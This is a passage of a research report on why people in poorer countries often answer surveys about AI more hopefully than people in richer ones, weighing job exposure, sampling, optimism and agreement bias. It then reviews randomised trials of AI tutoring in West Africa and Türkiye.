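Whether younger or older people worry more about AI depends on the question. In some countries, people aged 18 to 34 were the most likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to TechSpot. But older people were still more often concerned about AI in daily life, АПН reports. The recent rise in that concern came mainly from young people, especially in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia, of which only Brazil is a middle-income country.

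S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026), a survey of internet users, reports that Americans under 35 were the age group most likely to think AI might take their job. Young adults in India also stood out, strongly agreeing that AI would replace jobs.

The age mix of each country also complicates comparisons between all adults. Roughly half of Nigerian and Kenyan adults are under 35, compared with little more than a quarter of British adults. If older people are more concerned about AI, the British figure will be higher for that reason alone. Suppose that in both countries 30% of the young and 50% of everyone else are concerned. In a country where half of adults are young, the overall figure is 40%. Where a quarter are young, it is:

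0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 50% = 45%

The five-point gap has nothing to do with wealth, since people of the same age hold the same views in both places. An effect of this size could explain only a small part of the gaps that Pew found. On the question about jobs, the effect may even be reversed, because young people in many places are more pessimistic than older people. The best way to test the Youth AI Survey's claim would be to compare 18-to-34-year-olds in Nigeria, Kenya and India with those in Britain and the United States.

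### Worry about one's own job

The pattern changes when researchers ask workers about their own jobs. Nana Bianca's *Will AI Replace Jobs?* reprints results from Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI), a survey of more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries. The survey asked people how likely they thought a computer or machine was to replace them at work within ten years.

| Country | Definitely or probably yes |
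|---|---|
| India | 75% |
| Pakistan | 72% |
| Kenya | 66% |
| Mexico | 65% |
| Chile | 64% |
| South Africa | 61% |
| United States | 48% |

Indians were 27 points more likely than Americans to expect a machine to replace them. In S&P Global's survey of internet users, Indians were also more likely to think AI might take their job (about two-thirds did, compared with half of Americans). South Koreans were as likely as Indians to think so, so this worry isn't confined to poorer countries.

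A third survey grouped countries by income. According to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*, net concern about losing jobs to AI was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. A net figure is usually the percentage who are worried minus the percentage who are not. This makes differences look large, because the figure changes by 20 points if 10% of people switch from one side to the other.

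India's score was +40 and the Philippines' +61, the highest of all, while Sweden's was −44 and Denmark's −42. This is almost the reverse of Pew's result by income, and the Philippines shows how both can be true. When Pew asked Filipinos for a 20-year forecast, more said they were unsure than said they expected fewer jobs. Yet Filipinos were the most worried in a 29-country survey by the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), a network of research institutes. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 82% of them were worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The figure was 68% in the United States and 43% in Finland, and the average was about 60%.

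A person can be very worried about something without knowing whether it will happen. A call-centre worker in Manila might not know whether the Philippines will have more jobs in 2046 and still be very worried about her own. The questions also differ in whose jobs they cover and over what period. Broadly, people in rich countries make gloomier forecasts about employment, while people in several poorer countries feel more at risk themselves.

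The Youth AI Survey found both hope about work and worry about income. These results fit this summary better than they fit the claim in allAfrica that the young people are "generally more optimistic".

### How much of the difference lies between countries

Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest is variation among people in the same country.

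The measure is called the intraclass correlation. For a yes-or-no answer, such as being worried or not, researchers commonly calculate it as:

intraclass correlation = V / (V + π²/3)

V is the variance between countries on the model's log-odds scale, and π²/3 (about 3.29) is the standard value for the variance among individuals on the same scale.

Even a correlation as small as 6% allows for substantial gaps between countries. At 6%, V is 0.21 and its square root, the standard deviation between countries, is 0.46. If the average were 60% worried, a country one standard deviation above it would have 70% worried and a country one standard deviation below it 49%. About two-thirds of countries would fall within that 21-point range.

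Both descriptions are correct. Pollsters can detect differences between countries, but being Indian or Finnish only weakly predicts what a person thinks. Any claim about what "young Africans believe" leaves out most of the disagreement among them.

The ISSP results are also limited as evidence about the present because the national teams collected their data between late 2022 and early 2026. Some people answered before or soon after ChatGPT was released, and others when millions used chatbots every day, so part of the difference between two countries could come from when they were surveyed. Only a few of the 29 countries, including India, South Africa and the Philippines, are not high-income.

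### Gallup's opposite headline

Five days after Pew published its results, the polling company Gallup published a survey of 37 countries with much more positive results. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of those countries. In Pew's survey, people in 34 countries expected AI to cut jobs.

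The two results don't conflict, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot and expect it to put translators out of work.

Gallup also found a divide between Western countries and the rest of the world. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern overall, but worry was high in Western countries. Gallup named this the "Paradox of the Worried West". *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that worry about what lies ahead was generally greater in rich countries where a lot of people use AI every day.

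In Gallup's poll of young Americans, daily AI users were much less anxious about AI than people who never used it, so differences between countries don't show that using AI makes people afraid of it. A pattern between countries can be the opposite of the pattern within each country, as this invented example shows.

| | Daily users | Of whom worried | Others | Of whom worried | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
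| Richer country | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| Poorer country | 10% | 15% | 90% | 30% | 29% |

Within each country, daily users are half as worried as everyone else. The richer country has more daily users, but worry is still higher there because people are more worried at every level of use.

The research company Public First found a similar divide in a separate poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and South Africa. GZERO Media (2026) reports that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and that the United States and Canada had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse.

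### Ipsos's online panels and UNDP's telephone calls

The Ipsos AI Monitor, a regular international survey, tends to show some of the widest gaps between countries. In its 2024 edition, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

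Ipsos mostly questions people who have joined online panels, which requires a reliable internet connection, some spare time and enough schooling to fill in forms. Nearly everyone in Canada or the Netherlands meets those conditions, so a panel there can resemble the population. In India, Indonesia or South Africa, the people who meet them are more likely than average to live in cities, have stayed at school and earn a good income. Ipsos therefore advises readers to treat its results in such countries as the views of the more connected part of the population.

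Ipsos weights the answers, but that can't restore people who are missing altogether. Suppose that 40% of people in a poorer country are offline, and that 80% of those online and 40% of those offline are positive about AI. In a richer country 5% are offline, and the shares are 50% and 30%. An online survey would find 80% in the poorer country and 50% in the richer one, a gap of 30 points. The figures for everyone would be:

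Poorer country: 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 40% = 64%

Richer country: 0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 30% = 49%

The real gap is 15 points, half of what the online survey found. The Youth AI Survey has the same problem, but worse, because anyone could use the charity's link, while Ipsos sets quotas for its respondents.

An online panel would tend to miss people with no settled opinion, and Thailand may be an example. Thais in Ipsos's online survey were overwhelmingly positive about AI products, while Thai adults in Pew's sample most often answered "not sure" when asked about jobs. The two surveys asked different questions, so the contrast proves little.

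UNDP's 2025 survey is a useful check because its telephone interviews also reached people with little schooling. About half of respondents thought AI could automate their job, yet six in ten expected it to have a positive effect on their employment. In countries with low or medium scores on UNDP's index of income, health and education, 70% expected AI to make them more productive.

Hope about AI and work is therefore not confined to well-connected graduates. UNDP's results also confirm that many people are both hopeful and fearful. But its question about employment invited people to think of new opportunities, while Pew's asked about the number of jobs, and this difference matters a lot. In UNDP's survey, six in ten were hopeful about their own work. In Pew's, 27% expected more jobs in Nigeria, the most hopeful country by balance of opinion.

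### Before chatbots

Attitudes to AI already differed between regions before ChatGPT was released. In 2019 the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, launched the World Risk Poll, for which Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries. Gallup asked them, among other things, whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years.

In 2019, nearly half of North Americans expected AI to do mostly harm, compared with about one in ten people in East Asia. But Latin Americans, most of whom live in middle-income countries, were about as worried as North Americans, so the split was not simply between rich and poor. When Gallup repeated the question in 2021, about four in ten people worldwide expected AI mostly to help, and fewer than three in ten expected mostly harm.

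Few of the people interviewed in either year had ever used a chatbot, and many probably pictured robots when asked about AI. So their answers are better evidence of general attitudes to technology than of opinions about the tools that the Youth AI Survey's respondents use for their studies.

### How large the gaps are

Most rows in the table compare individual countries, often ones with results near the top or bottom of the range, so the typical gap between richer and poorer countries is smaller than the gaps listed here. The last column shows which side was more pessimistic.

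| Survey | Sample | Question | Richer | Poorer | Gap | Gloomier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2026 | National samples of adults, 37 countries | AI will mean fewer jobs in the country | United Kingdom 61% | Nigeria 26% | 35 points | Richer |
| Pew, 2026 | Same | More concerned than excited | United States 52% | Ghana under 27% | Over 25 points | Richer |
| Pew, 2025 | National samples of adults, 25 countries | More concerned than excited | United States 50% | India 19% | 31 points | Richer |
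| Ipsos, 2024 | Mostly online panels, 32 countries | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | United States 39% | Indonesia 80% | 41 points | Richer |
| GPO-AI | Over 1,000 people in each of 21 countries | A machine will replace me at work | United States 48% | India 75% | 27 points | Poorer |
| ISSP | National samples of adults, 29 countries | Worried that AI will take over many jobs | United States 68% | Philippines 82% | 14 points | Poorer |
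| S&P Global, 2026 | Internet users | AI might replace my job | United States about half | India two-thirds | About 17 points | Poorer |

Pew, Ipsos, GPO-AI and ISSP all leave out seven of the ten countries: Angola, Nepal, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. These include Tanzania and Zambia, where Barford and colleagues found the most positive answers, so the figures in the table cannot confirm or contradict that result.

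## Why people in poorer countries may answer more positively

People in poorer countries give more hopeful answers to most general questions about AI. This could be because of their jobs, the services they lack, their outlook on life, how little trouble AI has caused them so far, or how they answer surveys. Several of these explanations could be partly true, and the over-representation of educated, online respondents may widen the gap in some polls. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and existing surveys contradict some of them.

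### Fewer jobs that AI can do

If AI mainly threatens office work, people in countries with few office jobs have less to fear from it. This argument relies on economists' estimates of which jobs AI could affect. The latest are in *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. They combine an index of what generative AI can do with employment data from 135 countries. The paper did not study opinions, so any link between its figures and optimism is an inference.

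The index starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations. Researchers surveyed 1,640 workers, consulted experts and used AI models to score how far AI could automate each task. They classified occupations by the average score of their tasks and by how much the scores vary. Most of a clerk's tasks score high, so clerical jobs are in the top class, where automation is most likely. A psychologist's tasks are more mixed, and AI is more likely to help with some of them than to take over the job. The ILO calls both kinds of job "exposed", so an exposed job will not necessarily disappear.

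Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that about 32% of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to AI, compared with about 15% in low-income ones. An ILO model from 2025 gave 34% for high-income countries, 25% for upper-middle-income, 20% for lower-middle-income and 11% for low-income. The difference is mostly in jobs at risk of automation. About 17% of working women and 11% of working men hold such jobs in high-income countries, compared with less than 3% of either in low-income countries. The share of jobs in which AI could assist the worker varies much less.

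These figures fit Pew's finding that people in high-income countries more often expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But the difference in exposure is too small to explain the difference in opinion directly. Suppose everyone in an exposed job expected losses and nobody else did. On the 2025 figures, a high-income country would then be 14 points gloomier than a lower-middle-income one (34 minus 20), while Pew found a gap of 35 points between Britain and Nigeria. In a less extreme invented case, 60% of people in exposed jobs and 30% of everyone else expect losses:

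High-income: 0.34 × 60% + 0.66 × 30% = 40%

Lower-middle-income: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 30% = 36%

Exposure can explain more than these four points only if people also think about other people's jobs when they answer. They may well, since Pew asked about jobs in the whole country. A British nurse who reads that law firms are hiring fewer trainees may expect job losses even though her own job is safe.

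This explanation is weaker for the Youth AI Survey's respondents, most of whom had finished high school or university. Gmyrek and colleagues found that exposure among graduates ranges only from 32.5% in low-income countries to 37.7% in high-income ones. A graduate in Kampala therefore has nearly as much to lose as one in Manchester, and perhaps more, because office jobs make up a large share of the good jobs in poor countries. Poor internet access also gives graduates little protection. In low-income countries, 13.2% of graduates work in jobs at risk of automation, and 72% of those workers are already online.

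The true gap between graduates may be wider than five points. The ILO paper, which uses surveys from 46 countries, shows that workers in developing countries do less analytical work than people with similar jobs elsewhere. For example, an accountant who spends half the day on paper files does less work that a chatbot could take over.

Surveys have found that people in India and the Philippines worry more about their own jobs than Americans do, even though lower exposure should also make them less worried. Job exposure may therefore help explain people's forecasts about national employment, but it can't explain how secure they feel in their own jobs.

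### Scarce teachers, doctors and advisers

People in poorer countries may be more positive about AI partly because a chatbot is more useful to someone who has nobody else to ask. In Stuff, Barford and colleagues quote a 28-year-old self-employed man in Nepal who gave this kind of reason for hope, writing that AI could empower young people in developing countries by "improving access to knowledge, digital skills, and economic opportunities". GZERO Media also links optimism in developing countries to hopes that AI will bring growth and wider access to opportunities.

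People's views of AI may depend on what they would otherwise use. A student in Leeds and a student in Lusaka might get the same passable explanation of a chemistry problem from the same chatbot. It is a poor substitute for the Leeds student's tutor, who answers emails within the hour. The Lusaka student shares one teacher with 90 others and may have no other explanation available that evening. The two could rate the chatbot very differently, and both ratings could be accurate.

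If this explanation is correct, people with the worst access to a service should be the most hopeful about what AI can do for it. The gap in hopefulness between rich and poor countries should also be wider for education and health than for entertainment.

Respondents to the Youth AI Survey had higher hopes for learning than for work. This seems consistent with a shortage but isn't evidence of one, because adults in 28 rich and poor countries also put education above employment in 2022.

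India is hard to reconcile with the idea that people welcome AI mainly because their schools are failing. According to Ipsos' *India's Education Paradox* (2026), 51% of Indians rate their education system as good, compared with an average of 33% across 31 countries. Yet only 26% want to ban AI in schools, and Ipsos counts Indians among the strongest supporters of AI in education. However, Manifest Media's *72% Indians see a bright future for young people* (2026) notes that Ipsos' Indian respondents are better off than most Indians, and many of them probably went to better schools.

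Gallup's 37-country poll supports the more general idea that people value AI for its use in their own lives. Chalfant reports that in 25 of the countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18. These counts do not separate rich countries from poor ones, so they provide little evidence about shortages.

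Places that lack services often lack internet access too, which limits how much AI can help. Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO estimate that 12% of jobs in Mali are exposed to AI, but that only 10% of the workers in those jobs are online. That means just 1.2% of Malian workers have both a job that AI could affect and the internet access to use it. The researchers conclude that developing countries may feel AI's disruption sooner than its benefits, a much less hopeful forecast than most of the survey's respondents gave.

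The respondents' hopes also seem conditional. Barford and colleagues write that most respondents regard "leapfrogging", the idea that AI will let poor countries skip stages of development, as just talk until data is cheaper and the tools suit their languages and lives.

None of these surveys compares people who have a teacher or doctor nearby with people who do not, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The partners could test it by asking respondents how large their classes are or how long it takes them to reach a clinic.

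### A more hopeful outlook in general

Optimism about AI may be part of a broader optimism. If so, people who expect their country or their own lives to improve should also expect good things from AI, and people in poorer countries should be more hopeful about subjects unrelated to technology.

The African Youth Survey is useful here because it measured hope among young adults without using an online form. PSB Insights conducted 4,901 face-to-face interviews in 16 countries for the Ichikowitz Family Foundation. It interviewed about 300 people aged 18 to 24 in each country, half of them women, and offered no reward. For a random sample of 300, the margin of error is at most 5.7 percentage points. The true margin is wider because the interviews covered only 15 districts per country, with about 20 people in each.

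In the survey's headline result, 51% of young Africans are optimistic or excited about their country's future, up from 35% in 2024. Both figures seem to describe the eight countries included in every edition, whose 2026 results average 50.5%. The average for all 16 countries is 54%. Individual countries differ by far more than these two averages do, as this selection shows.

| Country | Optimistic or excited about the country's future | Country is heading in the right direction |
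|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 91% | 91% |
| Ghana | 73% | 72% |
| Zambia | 59% | 55% |
| Zimbabwe | 37% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 22% |
| South Africa | 25% | 23% |
| Kenya | 22% | 19% |
| Mozambique | 19% | 14% |

Four of the ten countries in the Youth AI Survey appear here (Kenya, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe), and Zambia is the only one where most young people were hopeful about their country. Yet Barford and colleagues found broadly positive attitudes to AI's role at work in almost every lower-income country, which suggests that attitudes to AI don't simply follow that hope.

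Ghana and Nigeria are an even clearer test. Young Ghanaians are 41 points more hopeful about their country than young Nigerians, but Pew found that almost the same share of adults in each country were mainly excited about AI (27% and 25%). In Public First's 15-country poll, Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would be good for society, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil, according to GZERO Media. Nigerians can evidently be hopeful about AI even though 76% of their young people think the country is on the wrong track.

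The explanation could still hold if young people are hopeful about their own future but not their country's. A young Kenyan might have given up on her government but still expect to do well, perhaps in another country. The African Youth Survey's question about the nation's future would not measure that kind of optimism.

Ipsos asked instead about young people's prospects, interviewing 23,537 adults in 31 countries between 19 June and 3 July 2026. Its *Education Monitor 2026* (2026) reports strong confidence in young people's future in many emerging economies and much less in most of Europe. Confidence was highest in India, where 72% said the country's young people have a bright future. But 76% of Indians also thought young people would have better opportunities abroad, so people can be confident about young people's future without being confident in the national economy.

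India and Britain also differ widely on questions that do not mention AI. In India, 70% consider degrees good value for money and 75% consider a degree very important for success in life. In Britain, the figures are 28% and 40%, both the lowest in the survey (Ipsos, *Great Britain least likely of 31 countries to see university degrees as essential*, 2026). These gaps of 42 and 35 points are as large as most gaps between individual countries on AI.

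Tuition fees and student debt explain some of the British scepticism about the value of university, and the Indian sample is well-off, which probably makes Indians look more hopeful than they are. Even so, Britons who doubt that university is worthwhile are unlikely to expect a chatbot to transform education. Broader optimism probably explains part of the contrast between India and Britain, especially on learning, but it does not explain differences within Africa well.

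### Less experience of AI's harms

People in poorer countries may also be more positive because AI has done them less harm so far. Restless Development makes part of this argument by suggesting that frequent use alerts people to risks they would not otherwise know about. If so, we would expect people with little experience of AI to worry less.

Inexperience can't be the main reason for the optimism of the Youth AI Survey's respondents, even if experience does increase worry. Almost two-thirds of them use AI every day, and the daily users were the most worried. The respondents knew about the risks, but many were hopeful anyway.

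Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether people who know less about AI are more positive about it. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that people who went online less often were more concerned in Pew's 2025 survey. In the 2026 survey, however, those who had heard a lot about AI were more worried about jobs.

A student in Lusaka can also use a chatbot every day without ever meeting anyone who has lost work to one. Young Americans are more likely to have met someone who has. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which Gmyrek and colleagues cite, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to that of their peers in less exposed occupations.

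American opinion has moved in a way that fits this version of the argument. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 percentage points, according to Pew Research Center. It rose by 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, 3 among those aged 50 to 64 and 5 among those 65 and over. The mix of occupations can't have changed enough in two years to explain this. Young people may have reacted to their own job searches, but they may equally have reacted to news about AI that their parents saw less of.

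If harm from AI makes people pessimistic, optimism in poorer countries should fade as AI starts to affect jobs there. So far there is little sign of a general decline. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, shows that the worldwide share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share who said the products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. To test the explanation properly, pollsters would have to ask people whether they or someone they know has lost work or money because of AI.

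### Agreement bias

Some of the gap may come from agreement bias rather than from views about AI. Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with a survey statement regardless of its content. If it is more common in poorer countries, more people there will agree that AI will improve their lives, and more will also agree that it will damage them.

*Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, a study of 236,089 consumers in 30 countries, found that the tendency to agree with survey statements differs significantly between countries. The best cultural predictor was "power distance", meaning how far people accept that some have much more power than others. Researchers usually rate India and many African countries higher on this measure than Britain or the United States, so the bias would probably exaggerate the gap between poorer and richer countries.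 According to the study, commercial pollsters rarely correct for it.

*Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys*, by He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, calculates national levels of agreement bias from eight multinational surveys. It treats this bias separately from social desirability, the wish to give a respectable answer. In a survey about AI, someone who wants to seem modern may agree that AI is useful but deny being afraid of it, whereas someone with agreement bias will say yes to both.

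Interviewers can also influence answers. *Age group differences in social and political interactions in Africa* (2020), an Afrobarometer working paper, discusses the theory that young people adapt their answers to please older interviewers, who have higher social standing. This could affect face-to-face surveys such as Pew's in Nigeria or the African Youth Survey. The Youth AI Survey had no interviewer, though its respondents knew that a charity and two universities would read their answers.

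An invented example shows how to estimate the bias when a survey includes opposite statements.

| Statement | Country A agrees | Country B agrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will help people like me | 75% | 55% | 20 points |
| AI will harm people like me | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

Suppose the two statements are mirror images, so that a more positive attitude raises agreement with the first exactly as much as it lowers agreement with the second. Agreement bias raises both equally. The gaps are then:

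bias + attitude = 20

bias − attitude = 5

Adding the two lines gives 2 × bias = 25, so agreement bias accounts for 12.5 points of the 20-point gap and attitude for the other 7.5. A pollster who asked only whether AI would help would therefore overstate the difference in attitude by 12.5 points. If people in Country A had instead been 20 points less likely to agree that AI would harm them, agreement bias would be zero.

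The calculation is weak because it assumes that the statements are opposites. A person can sincerely expect AI both to help her study and to reduce her pay. If such mixed feelings are more common in Country A, the calculation counts them as bias, and the true figure is below 12.5 points. This is a realistic problem, because hope and nervousness both rose within a year in the Stanford figures, and the way people answer surveys is unlikely to change that fast.

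Some psychologists also object to removing agreement bias altogether, because readiness to agree can be part of how a culture expresses its views. Ranking questions avoid the issue, since someone who has to rank AI's effects on learning, pay and family life can't put all three first. Harzing's *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) lists a study with 26 collaborators that compared rating and ranking as ways to reduce such bias.

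In surveys about AI, Indians are more hopeful than Americans on several questions, but they are also more likely to say yes when asked whether a machine will replace them at work. Agreement bias predicts this pattern, while most of the other explanations don't. Low exposure, a hopeful outlook and inexperience should all make people less worried about their jobs.

But agreement bias doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Pew had people choose between forecasts about jobs, rather than agree or disagree with a statement, and answers in Britain and Nigeria were still far apart. In the Ipsos survey, 78% of Indians supported a ban on social media for children under 14 and 57% supported a ban on smartphones in schools, but 61% opposed a ban on AI in schools. A habit of agreeing would have raised support for all three bans.

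### Where the evidence points

Job exposure to AI is the best-supported explanation for people's forecasts about jobs in their country, provided that they consider work other than their own. The contrast between India and Britain gives some support to the idea that a generally more optimistic outlook explains hopes about learning. Agreement bias probably inflates agreement on yes-or-no and agree-or-disagree questions, but nobody has measured by how much for questions about AI.

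All three explanations fit the Youth AI Survey less well than surveys of whole populations. Its respondents are educated enough to want the office jobs that AI threatens, and many live in countries whose young people are pessimistic about the national future. It is also unclear how many of the survey's questions asked respondents to agree with a statement. The scarcity of teachers and doctors may be the most natural explanation for respondents' hopes about learning, but it is the one explanation no survey has tested directly.

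In a second survey, the partners could test these explanations by asking what job each respondent has or wants, who else could help with studies or health problems, and how the respondent expects life to go apart from AI. They could also show half the respondents a hopeful statement about AI and the other half its opposite. If the gap between the ten countries and Britain disappeared among people who gave similar answers to one of these questions, that would be strong evidence for the explanation it tests.

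## Whether AI has brought better learning and work so far

In some of the surveyed countries, researchers have begun to test whether AI improves learning and work, the respondents' two main hopes. Pupils have learned more in several trials where teachers ran AI lessons, but they have often learned less when they used a chatbot without guidance. There is less evidence on work. In a Kenyan trial, AI advice seems to have helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones.

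The most reliable evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets AI. The groups with and without AI start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to AI rather than to keener pupils choosing it.

### Maths lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone, one of the ten countries, from October to December 2025. It involved 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes at 12 government-supported schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Google's chatbot, Gemini, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

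Pupils used Gemini's Guided Learning setting, which mostly responds with questions that lead towards an answer. They worked in pairs at a tablet or computer, one typing while the other took notes. Their teacher set the goals, wrote the opening prompts, walked around to help and led a discussion at the end.

After adjusting for earlier scores, the Gemini classes ended the term 0.258 standard deviations ahead. A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils are within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation were 15 marks on a test out of 100, the gain would be about 4 marks (0.258 × 15).

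This would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, past about five classmates in a class of 50. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so she could plausibly end up between the 51st and 69th percentiles.

Google also describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which sounds implausible for about 12 hours of lessons. The figure is so high partly because pupils in poorer countries typically learn little in a year. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) counts one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries. By that measure, a normal year adds at most 0.21 standard deviations (1 ÷ 4.7), so even a few extra marks equal more than a year of progress.

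Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. Google estimates that the effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation in a pupil's starting score, from 0.250 at the baseline average:

One standard deviation above: 0.250 + 0.195 = 0.445

One standard deviation below: 0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055

The weaker pupil gained almost nothing. Girls and boys benefited about equally, and reading ability made little difference. But the whole gain came from grade 8, where it was 0.351. In grade 7, which had only 16 of the 48 classes, the Gemini pupils did slightly worse than the others (−0.078).

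The overall result is also close to what chance could produce. Without the adjustment for earlier scores, the gain was 0.216 with a standard error of 0.137, which is not statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because the Gemini classes started slightly behind, but a second similar trial could easily show a much smaller effect.

Google had an interest in a good result, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write the tests and score them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. A bigger problem is that the Gemini classes also got devices, pair work and specially prepared lessons. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole package, as Google acknowledges, and can't show how much of the gain came from AI.

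Other schools may find the package hard to copy. Each participating school had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed faults. The World Bank (2026) reports that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access.

In the Gemini classes, 69% of pupils reached the 12-hour target. This surprised Google, because only about 5% of people typically take up new educational technology voluntarily. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because pupils have little choice about using Gemini when their teacher uses it in class. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announces more trials in other countries and says tools should bring the largest gains to the pupils who need them most.

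### Nigeria, Ghana and the average across trials

Two earlier trials in West Africa also found gains. In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues tested six weeks of after-school English lessons in which first-year senior secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance. Girls and stronger pupils gained most. The overall score rose by 0.31 standard deviations, but it included questions about AI and digital skills, which the programme taught. The gain of 0.21 in the pupils' regular third-term exam is a better guide to what they learned for school.

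In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues gave pupils two half-hour sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, for eight months. The sessions were added to normal maths lessons, so some of the gain of 0.36 may simply come from the extra time spent on maths.

The table shows where each effect would put a pupil who would otherwise be exactly in the middle. All figures except those for Sierra Leone come from the World Bank.

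| Trial | Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Middle pupil's new percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Maths | +0.36 | 64th |
| Nigeria | English, AI and digital skills | +0.31 | 62nd |
| Sierra Leone | Maths | +0.26 | 60th |
| Nigeria | Third-term exam | +0.21 | 58th |
| Average of six studies | Various | +0.12 | 55th |
| Türkiye, tutor with safeguards | Maths | −0.05 | 48th |
| Türkiye, ordinary chatbot | Maths | −0.09 | 46th |

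The average comes from *Can EdTech Close Learning Gaps?*, a paper by Burneo, Dinarte-Diaz and colleagues that the World Bank commissioned as background for its report. The average combines 17 estimates, of which ten are from the United States, three from Africa and none from South Asia. The Sierra Leone trial is too recent to be included. The World Bank warns that small pilot studies may inflate the average, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes.

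### Using a chatbot without a teacher

The trials in Africa are a poor match for how the survey's respondents use AI. According to Restless Development, the respondents mostly use general chatbots to learn skills and do academic work, presumably without a teacher in the room. They are also adults, while the trials involved school pupils.

The Turkish trial is closer to this kind of use. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) recounts that some of the nearly 1,000 secondary pupils in the trial had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. They scored 48% higher in practice than pupils without AI, but about 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. Other pupils used a version with safeguards, which gave hints. They avoided that drop but did no better in the exam than pupils without AI.

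The World Bank describes a study of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12, by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, that covers a longer period. About 80% of the pupils were using AI by 2025. In the six months after pupils first used AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they spent much less time on homework, but their grades in monthly class exams fell by 20%. Exam grades fell less among pupils who kept spending as much time on homework.

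This was not a randomised trial, so pupils may have turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the chatbot was doing the homework, which would make AI look helpful to a teacher who saw only the homework.

Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, found something similar in data from the educational publisher McGraw Hill. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from problems that AI can easily solve fell by 26.9%. Their odds of answering correctly in supervised tests fell by 25%. For a student who previously had a 70% chance of getting a question right, the calculation is:

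Odds before: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33

Odds after: 0.75 × 2.33 = 1.75

New chance: 1.75 / 2.75 = 64%

A drop from 70% to 64% is a real loss, though less dramatic than "25%" suggests.

None of this shows that the respondents are wrong about their own learning. A pupil can get a mark for homework answers she doesn't understand, but a 27-year-old who wants to repair phones or write code for a living has much less reason to skip the learning. The homework studies are therefore more relevant to respondents' academic work than to the skills they teach themselves.

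University students can also gain when their lecturers design the tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised exams on paper. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher after one session and 3.9 points higher a week later. Some of the benefit may fade within a week, although the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. The Sierra Leone trial tested pupils only at the end of the programme, so it didn't measure how much they remembered months later.

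### Business advice in Kenya

In countries where most people work for themselves or in tiny firms, much of the better work respondents hope for would have to come through small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis, David Holtz and colleagues tested how generative AI affected entrepreneurs' performance in Kenya.

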